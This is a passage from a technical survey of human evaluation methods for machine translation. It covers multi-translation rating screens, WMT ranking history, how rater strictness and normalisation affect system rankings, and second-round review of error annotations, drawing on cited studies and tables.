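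Raters spend much of their time searching for errors, and software can do part of the search. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, gave ESA raters translations in which software had already marked possible errors. The time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31 with no loss of quality, and the researchers found little sign that raters simply accepted the software's suggestions.

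## Showing several translations at once

Software that marks likely errors helps raters find them faster. Showing raters several translations of the same source on one screen can do the same, because a rater who finds an error in one translation knows where to look in the others. Showing the translations together may also make the scores more consistent.

### What a shared screen changes

When one rater scores both systems' translations of the same text, the effects of text difficulty and rater strictness cancel out, even if the translations appear on separate screens. The rater's attention may still lapse or their mood change between the two scores, and showing both translations on one screen can remove some of the noise this causes.

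Suppose two systems mistranslate the same word, a major error worth 5 MQM points, and a rater notices such errors half the time. If the translations appear on separate screens, the rater will mark the error in only one of them in half of all cases, which creates a 5-point gap between translations that are equally wrong. These false gaps favour each system equally often, so they add noise but no bias. On a shared screen, a rater who notices the error in one translation can see that the other has it too, which removes the false gap. Such lapses in noticing errors are common, as MQM raters showed when they repeated their own work.

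*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar et al.) reports two further benefits: raters can judge a translation better when they see other translations of the same text, and they read the source and its context only once. Showing the translations together also limits the effect of drift, because a rater who has become stricter by the end of a session is equally strict with every translation on the screen.

### Why WMT stopped ranking translations

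*Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) describes the last WMT campaign to base its official ranking on raters who compared several translations on one screen. Each screen showed a source sentence, a human reference and up to five translations in random order. The rater ranked the translations from 1 to 5 and could give ties. The organisers split each ranking into pairs, so five translations gave ten comparisons, and used TrueSkill to estimate each system's ability from its wins and losses.

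The raters came from 33 research groups and produced 569,287 comparisons. They agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.36 between raters and 0.53 between a rater's first and second judgement of the same pair.

Ranking required many more comparisons as more systems took part, since ten systems form 45 pairs and twenty form 190. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) gives this growth as the reason WMT switched to Direct Assessment (DA), where each new system adds only its own ratings.

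Another problem was that a system did better when shown beside weak competitors than beside strong ones. Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011) had pointed this out in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*.

The organisers tried DA alongside ranking in 2016, and the two methods' system scores correlated at between 0.92 and 0.997 for seven language pairs. Graham (2016) estimated in the conference slides *Direct Assessment* that ranking took about eight hours of work per system and DA about two and a half. Crowd workers could also do all the rating for translations into English, though the organisers discarded about half of their scores after quality checks.

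DA removed the neighbour problem by showing each translation alone, but raters could no longer compare translations directly. *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support* (Sakaguchi and Van Durme, 2018) combined the two approaches by showing raters five translations at once and asking them to score each from 0 to 100. On German-to-English data from the 2016 campaign, this method came closer to the official ranking than DA did with the same number of ratings.

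### Two translations side by side

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, compared three ways of rating:

- ordinary MQM, with one translation on the screen;
- side-by-side MQM, where the rater marks errors in two translations of the same source;
- plain preference, where the rater sees two translations and chooses one as better or much better, or calls them about the same, without marking errors.

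The study used news texts from the 2023 WMT campaign, with 377 segments from Chinese to English and 104 from English to German. For each language pair, it used five pairs of systems that an automatic metric could not distinguish. The raters were professional translators who regularly do MQM work, eight for Chinese to English and ten for English to German. The same three raters judged each document in all three settings.

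The table gives results for Chinese to English first, then English to German. Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha. The last row counts how many of the ten system pairs differed significantly at the 5% level.

| | Ordinary MQM | Side-by-side MQM | Plain preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, all pairs of systems | 0.22 / 0.23 | 0.25 / 0.36 | 0.24 / 0.24 |
| Agreement, best two systems | 0.16 / 0.12 | 0.24 / 0.26 | 0.21 / 0.16 |
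| Shared errors marked in both translations | 27% / 45% | 68% / 79% | |
| Segments where the two systems tied | 7% / 7% | 17% / 12% | 19% / 16% |
| Pairs of systems that differed significantly | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Agreement rose most for the best two systems, where developers need it most, but it remained low. The effect of side-by-side MQM also depended on segment length. From Chinese to English, it raised agreement on the shortest third of segments from 0.22 to 0.32, but lowered agreement on the longest third from 0.20 to 0.17. From English to German, it raised agreement on long segments too.

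The largest gain was in consistency. If two translations both contain the phrase "arabica beans", a rater who marks "arabica" as an error in one should also mark it in the other. Side-by-side raters did this far more often. However, their consistency also rose for systems they had never seen next to each other, from 27% to 47% and from 46% to 64%. Song and colleagues suggest that rating translations side by side sharpened the raters' own standards. The raters may instead have become more consistent over time, since the ordinary ratings date from 2023 and the side-by-side ratings from 2024. About half of the gain for the systems shown together might therefore not come from showing them together.

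Side-by-side MQM had better agreement but did not separate more systems, and in one case it separated fewer. Ordinary MQM put the German human reference significantly ahead of GPT-4, but side-by-side MQM showed almost no gap between them.

Plain preference separated the most pairs, and Song and colleagues estimate that it costs about a third less than MQM. It may separate more pairs because a system can lose at most 2 points on each segment, so a few disastrous segments cannot outweigh many small advantages. That cap also makes it less informative about how bad a system's worst errors are.

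All three settings put the systems of every Chinese-to-English pair in the same order. From English to German, they disagreed about one pair of online services:

| | ONLINE-A | ONLINE-Y | Leader | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MQM | −0.16 | −0.08 | ONLINE-A | 0.029 |
| Side-by-side MQM | −0.18 | −0.10 | ONLINE-A | 0.014 |
| Plain preference | 0.43 | 0.38 | ONLINE-Y | 0.258 |

Lower is better on all three scales. The MQM scores are negative because the researchers rescaled each rater's scores to an average of zero. In the plain preference setting, raters called the two services equal in 37% of judgements. A team using MQM would have chosen ONLINE-A, while a team asking only for preferences would have had no good reason to choose either.

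For Chinese-to-English translation, one rater marked so many more errors than the others that Song and colleagues removed every segment that rater had worked on. The results above use the remaining 220 of the 377 segments.

Clear criteria might improve agreement on preferences. In *FiRE* (2026), three raters used explicit criteria to compare translations into Chinese from English and Russian, and their kappa was between 0.57 and 0.81. However, the systems ranged from a small open model to GPT-4o, and raters can easily agree about pairs that differ so much in quality.

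### Up to four translations on one screen

Marking errors in pairs of translations becomes impractical with many systems. In contrastive ESA (cESA), Zouhar and colleagues show several translations of a whole document side by side. The rater marks errors and gives scores as in ordinary ESA. A system's result is still the average of its scores, so TrueSkill is not needed.

The researchers also changed ESA itself. Raters get a longer tutorial and choose scores in steps of 5, with descriptions of five score ranges. A score from 65 to 80, for example, means the translation needs light proofreading. Professional translators tested the original and changed versions in a small trial with four systems, and both versions showed one translation at a time.

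The main experiment varied the number of translations per screen. It used 97 English segments from the 2025 WMT campaign, in 38 documents, with Japanese translations by nine machine systems and a human translator. The researchers added two duplicates to measure how consistently raters scored the same translation. This made twelve translations per document, shown one, two, three or four per screen. Each rater saw all twelve translations of a document in only one of these layouts, and a second group of raters repeated the work.

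In the table, disagreement is the average difference in points between two scores for the same translation. Stability is the average Kendall's tau between the ranking from a random sample of the data and the ranking from all of it, for samples of 10% to 90%.

| | Seconds per segment | Errors marked per segment | Disagreement between raters | Disagreement with own earlier score | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
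| Small trial, ordinary ESA | 151.0 | 2.8 | 15.9 | 5.9 | 0.964 |
| Small trial, cESA, one per screen | 167.3 | 3.5 | 13.4 | 5.5 | 0.962 |
| Main experiment, one per screen | 77.8 | 1.9 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 0.802 |
| Two per screen | 55.4 | 1.3 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 0.786 |
| Three per screen | 53.7 | 1.5 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 0.813 |
| Four per screen | 59.3 | 1.6 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 0.797 |

In the small trial, the new instructions and scale reduced disagreement but made the work about 11% slower. Zouhar and colleagues write that these changes also made the ranking more stable, but their figures show stability falling slightly, from 0.964 to 0.962.

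In the main experiment, raters worked fastest, disagreed least with each other and produced the most stable ranking when they saw three translations per screen, which is the number the researchers recommend. Six raters said how many translations they could handle at once, and their answers were two, two, three, three, three and four.

Some results count against showing several translations at once. Raters were slightly less consistent with their own earlier scores when they saw three translations together than when they saw one (10.5 points against 9.7), though the difference is within the margin of error. They were clearly less consistent with two (14.1). They also marked fewer errors whenever they saw more than one translation, although one argument for comparing translations is that it exposes errors raters would otherwise miss. In Song's experiment, by contrast, raters who saw translations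 side by side found more major accuracy errors in translations from Chinese.

### How much time a shared screen saves

With three translations per screen, the time per segment fell by 31%. Raters marked 21% fewer errors, and the time per marked error fell by 13%. Together these account for the whole saving, most of which corresponds to the drop in marked errors. The experiment doesn't show whether raters skipped errors that mattered, which would have lowered the quality of the evaluation, or only stopped marking things that weren't really errors.

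Showing four translations at once saved less time per translation than showing two. If the only saving came from reading the source once per screen, the drop from 77.8 to 55.4 seconds would imply that raters spend about 45 seconds reading each source segment and 33 seconds working on each translation. Four translations per screen would then take about 44 seconds each, but they took 59.3. Comparing four long texts evidently takes extra time.

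The time saved also varied by type of text. With three translations per screen, evaluation time fell from 81.1 to 43.0 seconds for news and from 100.3 to 71.3 seconds for speech, but stayed at about 55 seconds for social media posts.

Zouhar and colleagues describe the 31% as a reduction in time compared with standard ESA, but the main experiment had no standard ESA group. They measured the reduction against cESA with one translation per screen. If that version of cESA was 11% slower than standard ESA, as in the small trial, standard ESA would have taken about 70 seconds and the reduction would be about 24%.

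Even the full 31% time saving improves precision only modestly. A team could collect 1.45 times as many ratings in the same time and, if the noise stayed the same, detect differences about 17% smaller.

### Less disagreement and smaller gaps

Lower disagreement helps a developer only if the real differences between systems do not shrink with it. In this experiment they did shrink:

| | One per screen | Three per screen |
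|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.4 | 83.2 |
| Algharb | 80.1 | 82.6 |
| Human translation | 75.5 | 81.3 |
| Command A | 76.5 | 78.1 |
| Laniqo (last of ten) | 58.0 | 64.5 |
| Gap between first and last | 22.4 | 18.7 |
| Disagreement between raters | 20.0 | 17.0 |

Raters who saw three translations per screen gave higher scores overall than raters who saw one, which left less room for scores to differ. The gap between the best and worst systems fell by 17%, and the disagreement between raters fell by 15%. Because these drops were similar, the ranking was almost as stable with one translation per screen as with three.

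Zouhar and colleagues also found that scores for different translations on the same screen differed by 12.9 points on average, compared with 17.8 for translations on different screens. They take this as a sign of greater consistency. It could also mean that raters distinguish less between translations they see together, and average differences alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

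Part of the fall from 20.0 to 17.0 may also come from differences in how strict the raters are, which do not affect the ranking when the same raters score every system. The standard deviation of the per-segment difference between two systems would be a more useful figure.

The choice of raters and texts may matter more than the layout. With one translation per screen, the small trial and the main experiment used the same method, but disagreement was 13.4 points in one and 20.0 in the other. The two experiments had different raters and a different mix of systems.

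The layout changed the order of some systems. The human translation ranked fifth, behind Command A and Claude 4, when raters saw one translation per screen, and third when they saw three or four. Comparing several versions may help raters notice strengths in the human translation that they miss when they see it alone, but this is a guess, since the correct ranking is unknown.

### A tool for shared screens

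Earlier rating tools made contrastive evaluation awkward. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) presents a free program that supports DA, MQM and ESA with one or more translations per screen. The program shows whole documents, lets raters go back and change their scores, and can insert deliberately damaged translations to check whether raters are paying attention. WMT chose the program for its planned 2026 contrastive evaluation.

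Pearmut's developers built it because many researchers skip human evaluation. They reviewed 82 papers on translation models from 2025 conferences, and 55 reported no human evaluation. They also asked five researchers to set up a small evaluation in Pearmut and in four other tools. Setup took 11 minutes on average in Pearmut and 19 to 25 in the others. Only Pearmut and a general tool called Label Studio worked for all five researchers.

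Ten bilingual raters then scored translations with ESA in both Pearmut and Appraise, WMT's longstanding tool. They took 124 seconds per translation in Pearmut and 145 in Appraise. This difference was within the margin of error, but the raters considered Pearmut faster and clearer to use. Their scores in both tools ranked three sets of translations correctly, but the researchers had made the sets very different in quality (average scores of about 95, 69 and 33 in Pearmut), so the test does not show whether either tool helps with close comparisons.

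### When neighbours change a score

In contrastive ESA, a system's score depends partly on the translations shown beside it, a problem that helped end ranking at WMT. Zouhar and colleagues found that the same system's translations scored about half a point lower on average beside a stronger neighbour than beside a weaker one. With three translations per screen, the drop was 0.6 points when they measured the neighbours' strength by the better of the two and 1.4 when they used the average of both. They report no margins of error for these figures.

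Half a point is small beside the 18.7 points between the best and worst systems, but the top two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Algharb, were only 0.6 points apart with three translations per screen. Suppose system A deserves 83.0 and system B 82.6, and a strong neighbour costs either of them 0.5 points. The outcome depends on how the screens are filled:

| | A's average | B's average | Apparent leader |
|---|---|---|---|
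| No strong neighbours | 83.0 | 82.6 | A by 0.4 |
| A always has a strong neighbour, B never | 82.5 | 82.6 | B by 0.1 |
| Each has a strong neighbour half the time | 82.75 | 82.35 | A by 0.4 |

Rating more segments would not correct the second case. It would only make the wrong result look more certain.

Zouhar and colleagues fill the screens at random, which should produce something close to the third case. With 38 documents, one system would still get somewhat more strong neighbours by chance, but this would typically move the gap by only about 0.06 points. Ordinary noise is a much bigger problem. With 97 segments and a standard deviation of 15 for the per-segment difference, the standard error is 1.5 points, and detecting a gap of 0.6 points with 80% power would take about 4,900 segments. Of the top two systems, Algharb led by 0.8 points with two translations per screen, while Gemini led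 in the other three layouts.

Random grouping does not remove the effect of the neighbours, and some consequences remain:

- Scores depend on which systems take part. The same translation may score lower in a campaign with strong competitors, so a team cannot safely compare its score with last year's.
- The best system never has a better neighbour, while the second-best sometimes does. With ten systems and three per screen, the top two share a screen in two cases out of nine. If that costs the second system half a point each time, the leader's advantage grows by about 0.1 points.
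- Some campaigns deliberately show strong systems together. Pearmut offers this option to save ratings, but it places the strong systems beside strong neighbours more often than the weak ones, which can shrink the gap between the two groups.

Zouhar and colleagues shuffled the order of the translations on the screen and found almost no difference between the scores for those shown first and those shown later. A translation's score might also depend on whether similar translations appear beside it, since a rater who has found an error in one will find it faster in a near copy and have time to look for more. The estimated effect was small and inconsistent, from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 1.1, depending on the layout and the measure of similarity.

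A team comparing an old and a new version of its own system can avoid the grouping problem by showing both versions on every screen, in random order, so that each always appears beside the other. However, neither Song and colleagues nor Zouhar and colleagues tested two versions of one system, which usually produce more similar translations than the competing systems in these experiments.

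## Dividing the work among strict and lenient raters

Suppose system X truly deserves an average of 82 points and system Y deserves 80. Two raters share the work. One scores every translation 6 points too low, the other 6 points too high. If the strict rater scores 70% of X's translations and 30% of Y's, the averages come out like this:

- X: 82 − 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 6 = 79.6
- Y: 80 − 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 6 = 82.4

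The worse system now leads by 2.8 points. The error in the gap is the difference between the two raters (12 points) times the difference between the shares of X and Y that the strict rater scores (0.4), which makes 4.8 points. A difference in shares of more than one sixth reverses this ranking, for example when the strict rater scores 59% of X and 41% of Y.

Chance alone can produce such a split. If a team has 40 documents of equal length and randomly sends each translated document to one of the two raters, the order of X and Y reverses about 7% of the time, even if the raters make no other errors.

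The error disappears when each rater scores both systems on the same documents. The strict rater gives X 76 and Y 74, the lenient one gives X 88 and Y 86, and both put X ahead by 2 points. The gap stays at 2 points even if the raters have unequal workloads. If the strict rater scores 70% of the documents, X averages 79.6 and Y averages 77.6.

Rating software can divide the work unevenly without anyone noticing. Zouhar and Kocmi warn that when raters draw their next item at random from a common pool, as in one of Pearmut's modes, a strict rater may see one system more often than the others. Assigning each rater's items in advance avoids this, but the plan fails if a rater drops out.

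### How often a repeated evaluation agrees with itself

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, measured how much the division of work matters. They collected MQM ratings of 181 English documents from the 2022 WMT campaign, translated into German by 15 systems and into Chinese by 13. The raters were professional translators, seven for German and six for Chinese. For each document, three of them rated every system's translation, producing nearly 140,000 segment ratings in total.

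Because everything had three ratings, the researchers could simulate many smaller evaluations, each using a subset of the ratings chosen according to a particular way of dividing the work. They then checked how often two simulated evaluations with the same design agreed.

Their measure, Stable Ranking Probability (SRP), works as follows:

- Take two studies with the same design, and list every pair of systems that differ significantly in the first.
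- Check whether the second study puts all of those pairs in the same order. Its own differences need not be significant.
- Repeat this for every ordered pair of studies. SRP is the share of ordered pairs that pass.

For example, suppose study 1 ranks three systems A, B, C and finds A and B significantly better than C. Study 2 ranks them A, C, B and finds only A significantly better than B. Checking study 1's significant results against study 2's ranking fails, because study 2 ranks C above B. The reverse check passes, because study 1 also ranks A above B. One of the two checks passes, so the SRP of these two studies is 0.5.

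Riley and colleagues wanted a measure strict enough that a single contradiction fails the whole comparison, because Kendall's tau mostly reflects pairs of systems that are easy to tell apart. In the German data, the weakest system had 2.96 penalty points per segment and the best had 0.81, so almost any study would separate them.

A study that finds no significant differences can't be contradicted, so an evaluation too small to detect any would have a perfect SRP. This weakness probably did not determine the results, because the researchers also tried about a dozen other measures, including Kendall's tau, which supported the same recommendations. They also acknowledge that a stable ranking can be wrong.

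### Grouping, workload and second ratings

The table shows what made the simulated rankings more stable.

| Choice | English to German | English to Chinese | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater scores all systems on a document, or no grouping | Grouping about doubled SRP | Grouping was much better | Group (strong) |
| Equal or very unequal workloads | Equal was better | Unequal was better | Equal, with training to reduce noise |
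| Normalised or raw scores, with grouping and equal workloads | Normalised was slightly better, more so in small studies | Normalised was modestly better | Normalise (weak) |
| One rating each on all documents, or two each on half of them | One rating was better | One rating was better | One rating |

Riley and colleagues also tested a partial form of grouping, in which each rater scored equal numbers of translations from every system but not necessarily of the same documents. This cancels a rater's general strictness, but not the difficulty of the texts or a rater's harshness on particular kinds of text. It worked much better than no grouping but generally worse than having the same rater score every system's translation of a document.

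These simulations may not capture everything that grouping changes. Every rater in the data rated all the systems' translations of each document they worked on. The "ungrouped" studies are subsets of these ratings, so they don't show how raters behave when they see only one or two versions of a text.

The evidence on workload is mixed. The German raters agreed better on single documents than the Chinese raters did (an average Kendall's tau of 0.40 against 0.29), but less well on the overall ranking of systems (0.69 against 0.85). In the most unequal Chinese studies, two raters each scored a different half of the documents. Each rater had enough documents for the disagreements to average out, so the studies produced nearly the same ranking. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares because they think these would work better for Chinese too if scores on single documents were less noisy,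 but they did not test this.

The result on second ratings agrees with the earlier calculation, which favoured using a fixed number of ratings on new segments rather than rating segments twice. But the disadvantage of second ratings shrinks when rater noise is large compared with the variation between texts. Riley and colleagues used expert raters who regularly do MQM, and they caution that their advice may not apply to non-experts.

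### Normalising scores

A team can also try to remove strictness after the ratings are in. The usual method is the z-score, which expresses each score as a distance from the rater's own average:

z = (score − rater's average) / rater's standard deviation

If a strict rater averages 74 with a standard deviation of 12, a score of 80 becomes +0.5. If a lenient rater averages 86 with the same standard deviation, 80 becomes −0.5. The formula therefore treats 80 as a good score from the strict rater and a poor one from the lenient rater. Dividing by the standard deviation also stops raters who spread their scores widely from dominating the average.

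Riley and colleagues tested two alternatives to the z-score for MQM. The first multiplies each rater's scores so that all raters have the same average. The second does the same, then gives more weight to raters who mark more errors, on the theory that they miss fewer. The z-score was the most reliable of the three, and it helped most when the work was badly divided. For Chinese, it could make up entirely for the lack of grouping, but for German it did not make up for unequal workloads.

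Z-scores are comparable across raters only if all the raters saw material of about the same quality. Suppose two raters are equally strict and both score correctly. The first scores system X's translations alongside excellent ones, and her scores average 88 with a standard deviation of 6. The second scores system Y's alongside poor ones, and his scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 15. An 82 for X becomes (82 − 88) / 6 = −1.0, and an 80 for Y becomes (80 − 70) / 15 = +0.67. The raw scores correctly ranked X's translation above Y's, but normalisation reversed the order.

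### Rankings that depended on the other systems

Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, examined whether this happened in the WMT campaigns of 2018 to 2020, which ranked systems by z-scores of Direct Assessment. Raters worked in tasks of about 100 translations. When they saw isolated sentences, nearly every task could include all the systems. In 2019 WMT began to show whole documents, each translated by one system, so a task no longer had room for every system. For English to Lithuanian that year, the system that appeared in the most tasks (51) shared only 23 to 31 of them with each competitor.

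If normalisation corrected only for differences between raters, removing one system would not change the order of the other systems. Knowles removed some of the scores, recalculated the z-scores and compared the new rankings with the old ones.

| Scores removed | Isolated sentences: order changed | Isolated sentences: clusters changed | Document context: order changed | Document context: clusters changed |
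|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 4 of 21 | 1 of 21 | 18 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Best system | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 | 17 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Worst system | 4 of 21 | 3 of 21 | 18 of 25 | 10 of 25 |

Many of these changes were small, such as two close systems trading places, but others affected results that readers notice. From English to German in 2020, the systems AFRL and PROMT shared a cluster, with AFRL slightly ahead. Knowles lowered the human translations' scores without changing those of either system. When she divided them by 1.25 or 1.5, AFRL moved into a higher cluster. When she divided them by 2, PROMT became significantly better than AFRL. From Chinese to English, VolcTrans no longer held first place alone after she lowered the human translations' scores, although that evaluation had about 2,000 ratings per system.

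These experiments don't show which ranking was right. Returning to isolated sentences would also keep raters from seeing errors of consistency.

For some language pairs, WMT recorded the task but not the rater, so the organisers normalised each task separately. If a rater gave the same score to two translations in different tasks, the translations could get different z-scores.

Normalisation can't correct for rating systems on different texts either. Knowles found that some English documents were easy for most Lithuanian systems and others hard, while each system was rated on a different selection. Lo and Knowles (2023), in *Data Sampling and (In)stability in Machine Translation Evaluation*, studied this effect without rater noise by using automatic metrics instead of raters. They compared the ranking on WMT's sample of texts with the ranking on the full test set. Where WMT had mostly drawn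 whole documents separately for each system, the two rankings differed in 34 of 43 cases according to one metric, YiSi-1. When all systems shared the same short excerpts, taken from documents in proportion to their length, the rankings differed in 18 of 43 cases in a typical run. The new method also covered more documents, which may explain part of the improvement.

In crowd evaluations, the choice between raw and normalised scores can still change the rankings. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), Lan-Bridge came first only on raw scores. The human reference came last whether raters had text alone or audio as well. The paper takes this as a sign that crowd workers struggled to tell human and machine translations apart, a problem that normalising scores cannot fix.

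### A shared set of translations for every rater

The safest basis for normalisation is a set of translations that every rater has scored. WMT collected such calibration sets for six language pairs in 2022, and Knowles and Lo (2024) analysed them in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*. For each language pair, 8 to 17 raters scored the same set of up to 100 segments, in the same order and with the same context, so any difference between their scores came from the raters.

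The raters used the scale from 0 to 100 very differently. One English-to-Japanese rater never gave less than 52, while most of the others gave some scores below 25. Another rater's scores were almost all close to 33, 67 or 100, which are marked on the slider. Agreement was often poor. For a typical pair of raters, the rank correlation ranged from 0.14 for English to Chinese to 0.48 for English to Czech, and a few pairs had slightly negative correlations.

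A z-score can shift and stretch a rater's scores but can't change the shape of their distribution. It can also magnify tiny differences. One rater gave all 100 scores between 83 and 87, with a standard deviation (SD) of about 0.8. After normalisation, a one-point difference between two of this rater's scores counts as much as a 36-point difference for a rater with an SD of 28, a typical value for overall ratings. On some screens, one point on the slider is only about six pixels wide.

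Knowles and Lo recommend calculating each rater's average and standard deviation from the shared set and using them to standardize all of that rater's scores. The raters' scoring habits on this set were similar to those in later tasks, which supports this. The correction is still rough. If the difference between two raters' scores for the same translation has an SD of 30 points, 100 shared segments measure the difference in their strictness to within about 3 points. In the opening example, where the strict rater's shares differed by 0.4, this would cut the typical error in the gap from 4.8 points to about 1.2, while good assignment would remove that error.

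A shared set adds little to the workload when each rater scores many segments. English-to-Chinese raters scored a median of 3,600 segments besides the shared 100, so the shared set made up under 3% of the total. For English-to-Japanese raters, the median was 800 and the share was 11%.

The set can also help a team choose or train its raters. Knowles and Lo caution that selecting only raters who agree may exclude legitimate differences, such as those between speakers of different dialects.

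Knowles and Lo found another way the division of work can distort scores. WMT checked raters' attention by repeating some documents with damaged sentences in them. Undamaged sentences that followed a damaged one scored 1.9 points lower on average than the same sentences in the original document, while those that came before any damage scored about the same. The drop did not appear for English to Japanese or in one earlier campaign. Still, a system could lose points because its documents had served as checks, so they advise leaving scores from the repeated documents out of system averages.

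### Doubts about grouping, and newer systems

Knowles and Lo don't consider it feasible for one rater to score every system's translation of the same text, because reading so many similar versions would tire the rater. Riley and colleagues recommend this approach, and their German raters did it for 15 systems, though the researchers did not measure fatigue. Showing several translations on one screen reduces the rereading. Dividing a long list of systems into smaller groups reduces it further but weakens comparisons between groups.

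These studies used translations from 2018 to 2022, and none has been repeated on current systems. Recent researchers have adopted the advice without testing it again. Song and colleagues took their normalisation method from Riley and colleagues. Popov and colleagues and Zouhar and colleagues both gave each rater every version of a text, but neither group compared this with a worse way of dividing the work.

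The cancellation of strictness follows from arithmetic, so it holds for any system. It matters more as systems converge, because a 12-point difference between raters introduces the same error whether the systems are 5 points or half a point apart. The size of the gain from grouping, the advice on workloads and the benefit of normalisation depend on the data, so new experiments could change them.

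A newer practice could also bring back the problem Knowles found. For 2026, WMT planned to rate weaker systems less and less as the campaign went on. A rater who joins early would see strong and weak systems and might average 70, while one who joins late would see mostly strong ones and might average 85. If the organisers normalised each rater's scores separately, a translation that both raters scored 85 would be well above average for the first and average for the second.

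### Assigning the work and checking it

For a comparison of a few systems, the evidence supports this procedure:

1. Choose one set of documents and have every system translate all of it.
2. Give all the translations of a document to the same rater, in random order and without the systems' names.
3. Shuffle the documents and deal them out so that each rater gets about the same amount of text and a similar mix of topics. If a rater drops out, pass on whole documents with all their translations.
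4. Before the main work, have all raters score the same small set of translations, ranging from poor to excellent. Talk to raters whose scores don't follow the others'.
5. Keep damaged translations in separate documents and leave those documents out of the averages.
6. Calculate the gap between two systems from scores by the same rater on the same segments. Use normalised scores as a check on the raw ones.

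The ratings themselves can reveal that the division of work has failed:

| Sign in the data | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A rater has scored more translations from one system than from another | Strictness no longer cancels |
| Raw and normalised scores rank the systems differently | Raters used the scale differently or saw different material |
| Removing one system changes the order of the others | Normalised scores depend on which systems each rater saw |
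| Removing one rater reverses the gap | The result rests on one person's judgement |
| A rater's average matches the others' on the shared set but not on the main work | That rater had easier or harder documents |
| A rater uses only a few neighbouring scores | Normalisation will exaggerate that rater's small differences |

If the team first sees signs of a problem after the ratings are in, it can still compare the two systems on the documents where the same rater scored both, and collect the missing ratings for the rest.

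## Having ratings reviewed a second time

Dividing the work well among raters cancels out differences in their strictness, but it doesn't catch the errors they miss. Popov and colleagues found that raters miss many errors. A reviewer who rereads the translation with the first rater's marks on the screen may find some of the errors that rater missed.

Riley and colleagues tested this procedure for MQM and call it re-annotation. The reviewer starts from a translation that already has error marks and can delete marks, change their position, category or severity, or add new ones. The edited marks replace the original ones.

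### Three kinds of earlier marks

The researchers used news texts from the 2023 WMT campaign. Sixteen systems translated 247 segments from Chinese to English, and 13 translated 100 segments from English to German, counting one human reference in each language pair as a system. The raters were professional translators with MQM experience.

Three raters had already rated each document from scratch. The same three then reviewed existing marks:

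- One of them, chosen at random, reviewed their own marks.
- The other two reviewed each other's marks.
- Two of the three also reviewed marks made by a program, with a different program for each.

One program, GEMBA-MQM, asks OpenAI's GPT-4 to list the errors in a translation. The other is a version of AutoMQM, a Google Gemini model trained further on WMT's MQM ratings from 2020 to 2022. The researchers did not tell the raters where any of the marks came from.

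The table shows what happened to every 100 earlier marks, for Chinese to English first and then English to German.

| | Own marks | Another rater's marks | A program's marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 81.3 / 83.4 | 61.9 / 67.3 | 48.0 / 47.5 |
| Changed | 7.8 / 6.4 | 12.8 / 11.7 | 23.3 / 27.6 |
| Deleted | 10.9 / 10.2 | 25.3 / 20.9 | 28.7 / 24.9 |
| New marks added | 30.1 / 41.0 | 59.2 / 54.6 | 173.8 / 202.1 |
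| Total after review | 119 / 131 | 134 / 134 | 245 / 277 |

Raters edited their own marks least and the programs' marks most, although they did not know where the marks came from. In every setting they added more marks than they deleted, and Riley and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of a review is finding missed errors. Some of the new marks may instead come from raters changing their minds about wording they had noticed and accepted the first time.

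Visible marks seem to influence reviewers strongly. Kocmi's MQM raters, who repeated their work from scratch, marked only about 30% of their earlier errors again. Riley's raters could see their earlier marks and kept more than 80% of them. The raters and texts were different, but the gap is large. Seeing the marks may help reviewers recognise real errors they would otherwise have missed the second time, or reviewers may find it easier to keep a mark than to question it.

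### Agreement on which translation is better

The researchers had no list of the true errors, so they could not check directly whether the reviewed marks were better. Instead, they measured whether raters who had worked separately agreed more often after a review. Their measure, pairwise ranking agreement, comes from *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) and gives credit for agreeing on ties, which are common in MQM. In the 2022 WMT data for English to German, 53% of all pairs of translations had the same score, mostly because neither translation contained an error.

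Suppose six systems translate the same sentence. Rater 1 gives the translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2 penalty points, and rater 2 gives them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1. Agreement is the share of the 15 possible pairs of translations in which both raters prefer the same translation or both score the two equally. These raters agree on the six pairs of flawless translations and the eight pairs of a flawless and a flawed one. They disagree only about which of the last two is worse, so their agreement is 14/15, or 0.93. A third rater who gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 never reverses rater 1's order but breaks all six ties, so those two agree on 9 of 15 pairs, or 0.60.

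Riley and colleagues calculated this figure for each source segment and averaged the results. They compared only ratings that had no rater in common.

| Ratings compared | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reviewed | 0.526 | 0.572 |
| One reviewed by the person who made it | 0.534 | 0.590 |
| One reviewed by another person | 0.549 | 0.613 |
| Both reviewed | 0.566 | 0.659 |

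When both sets of ratings had been reviewed, raters agreed on about 4 more pairs in 100 for Chinese to English and 9 more for English to German. Agreement rose by similar amounts when the two raters who reviewed each other swapped roles, from 0.536 to 0.573 for Chinese to English and from 0.576 to 0.646 for English to German. Raters also marked more of the same text. Their overlap, scored from 0 to 1 with half credit when they chose different severities, rose from 0.306 to 0.359 and from 0.324 to 0.394, in the same order.

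After review, two raters still disagreed on more than a third of the pairs. The researchers report no margins of error, and the German figures are based on only about 100 source segments.

### False marks that reviewers keep

A reviewer who trusts the earlier error marks too much will leave false ones in place. To test for this, the researchers added false error marks to one document per language pair. They chose one or two words that none of the three original raters had marked, labelled them as a major error in a random category, and mixed them with the real marks of the rater who had found the most errors.

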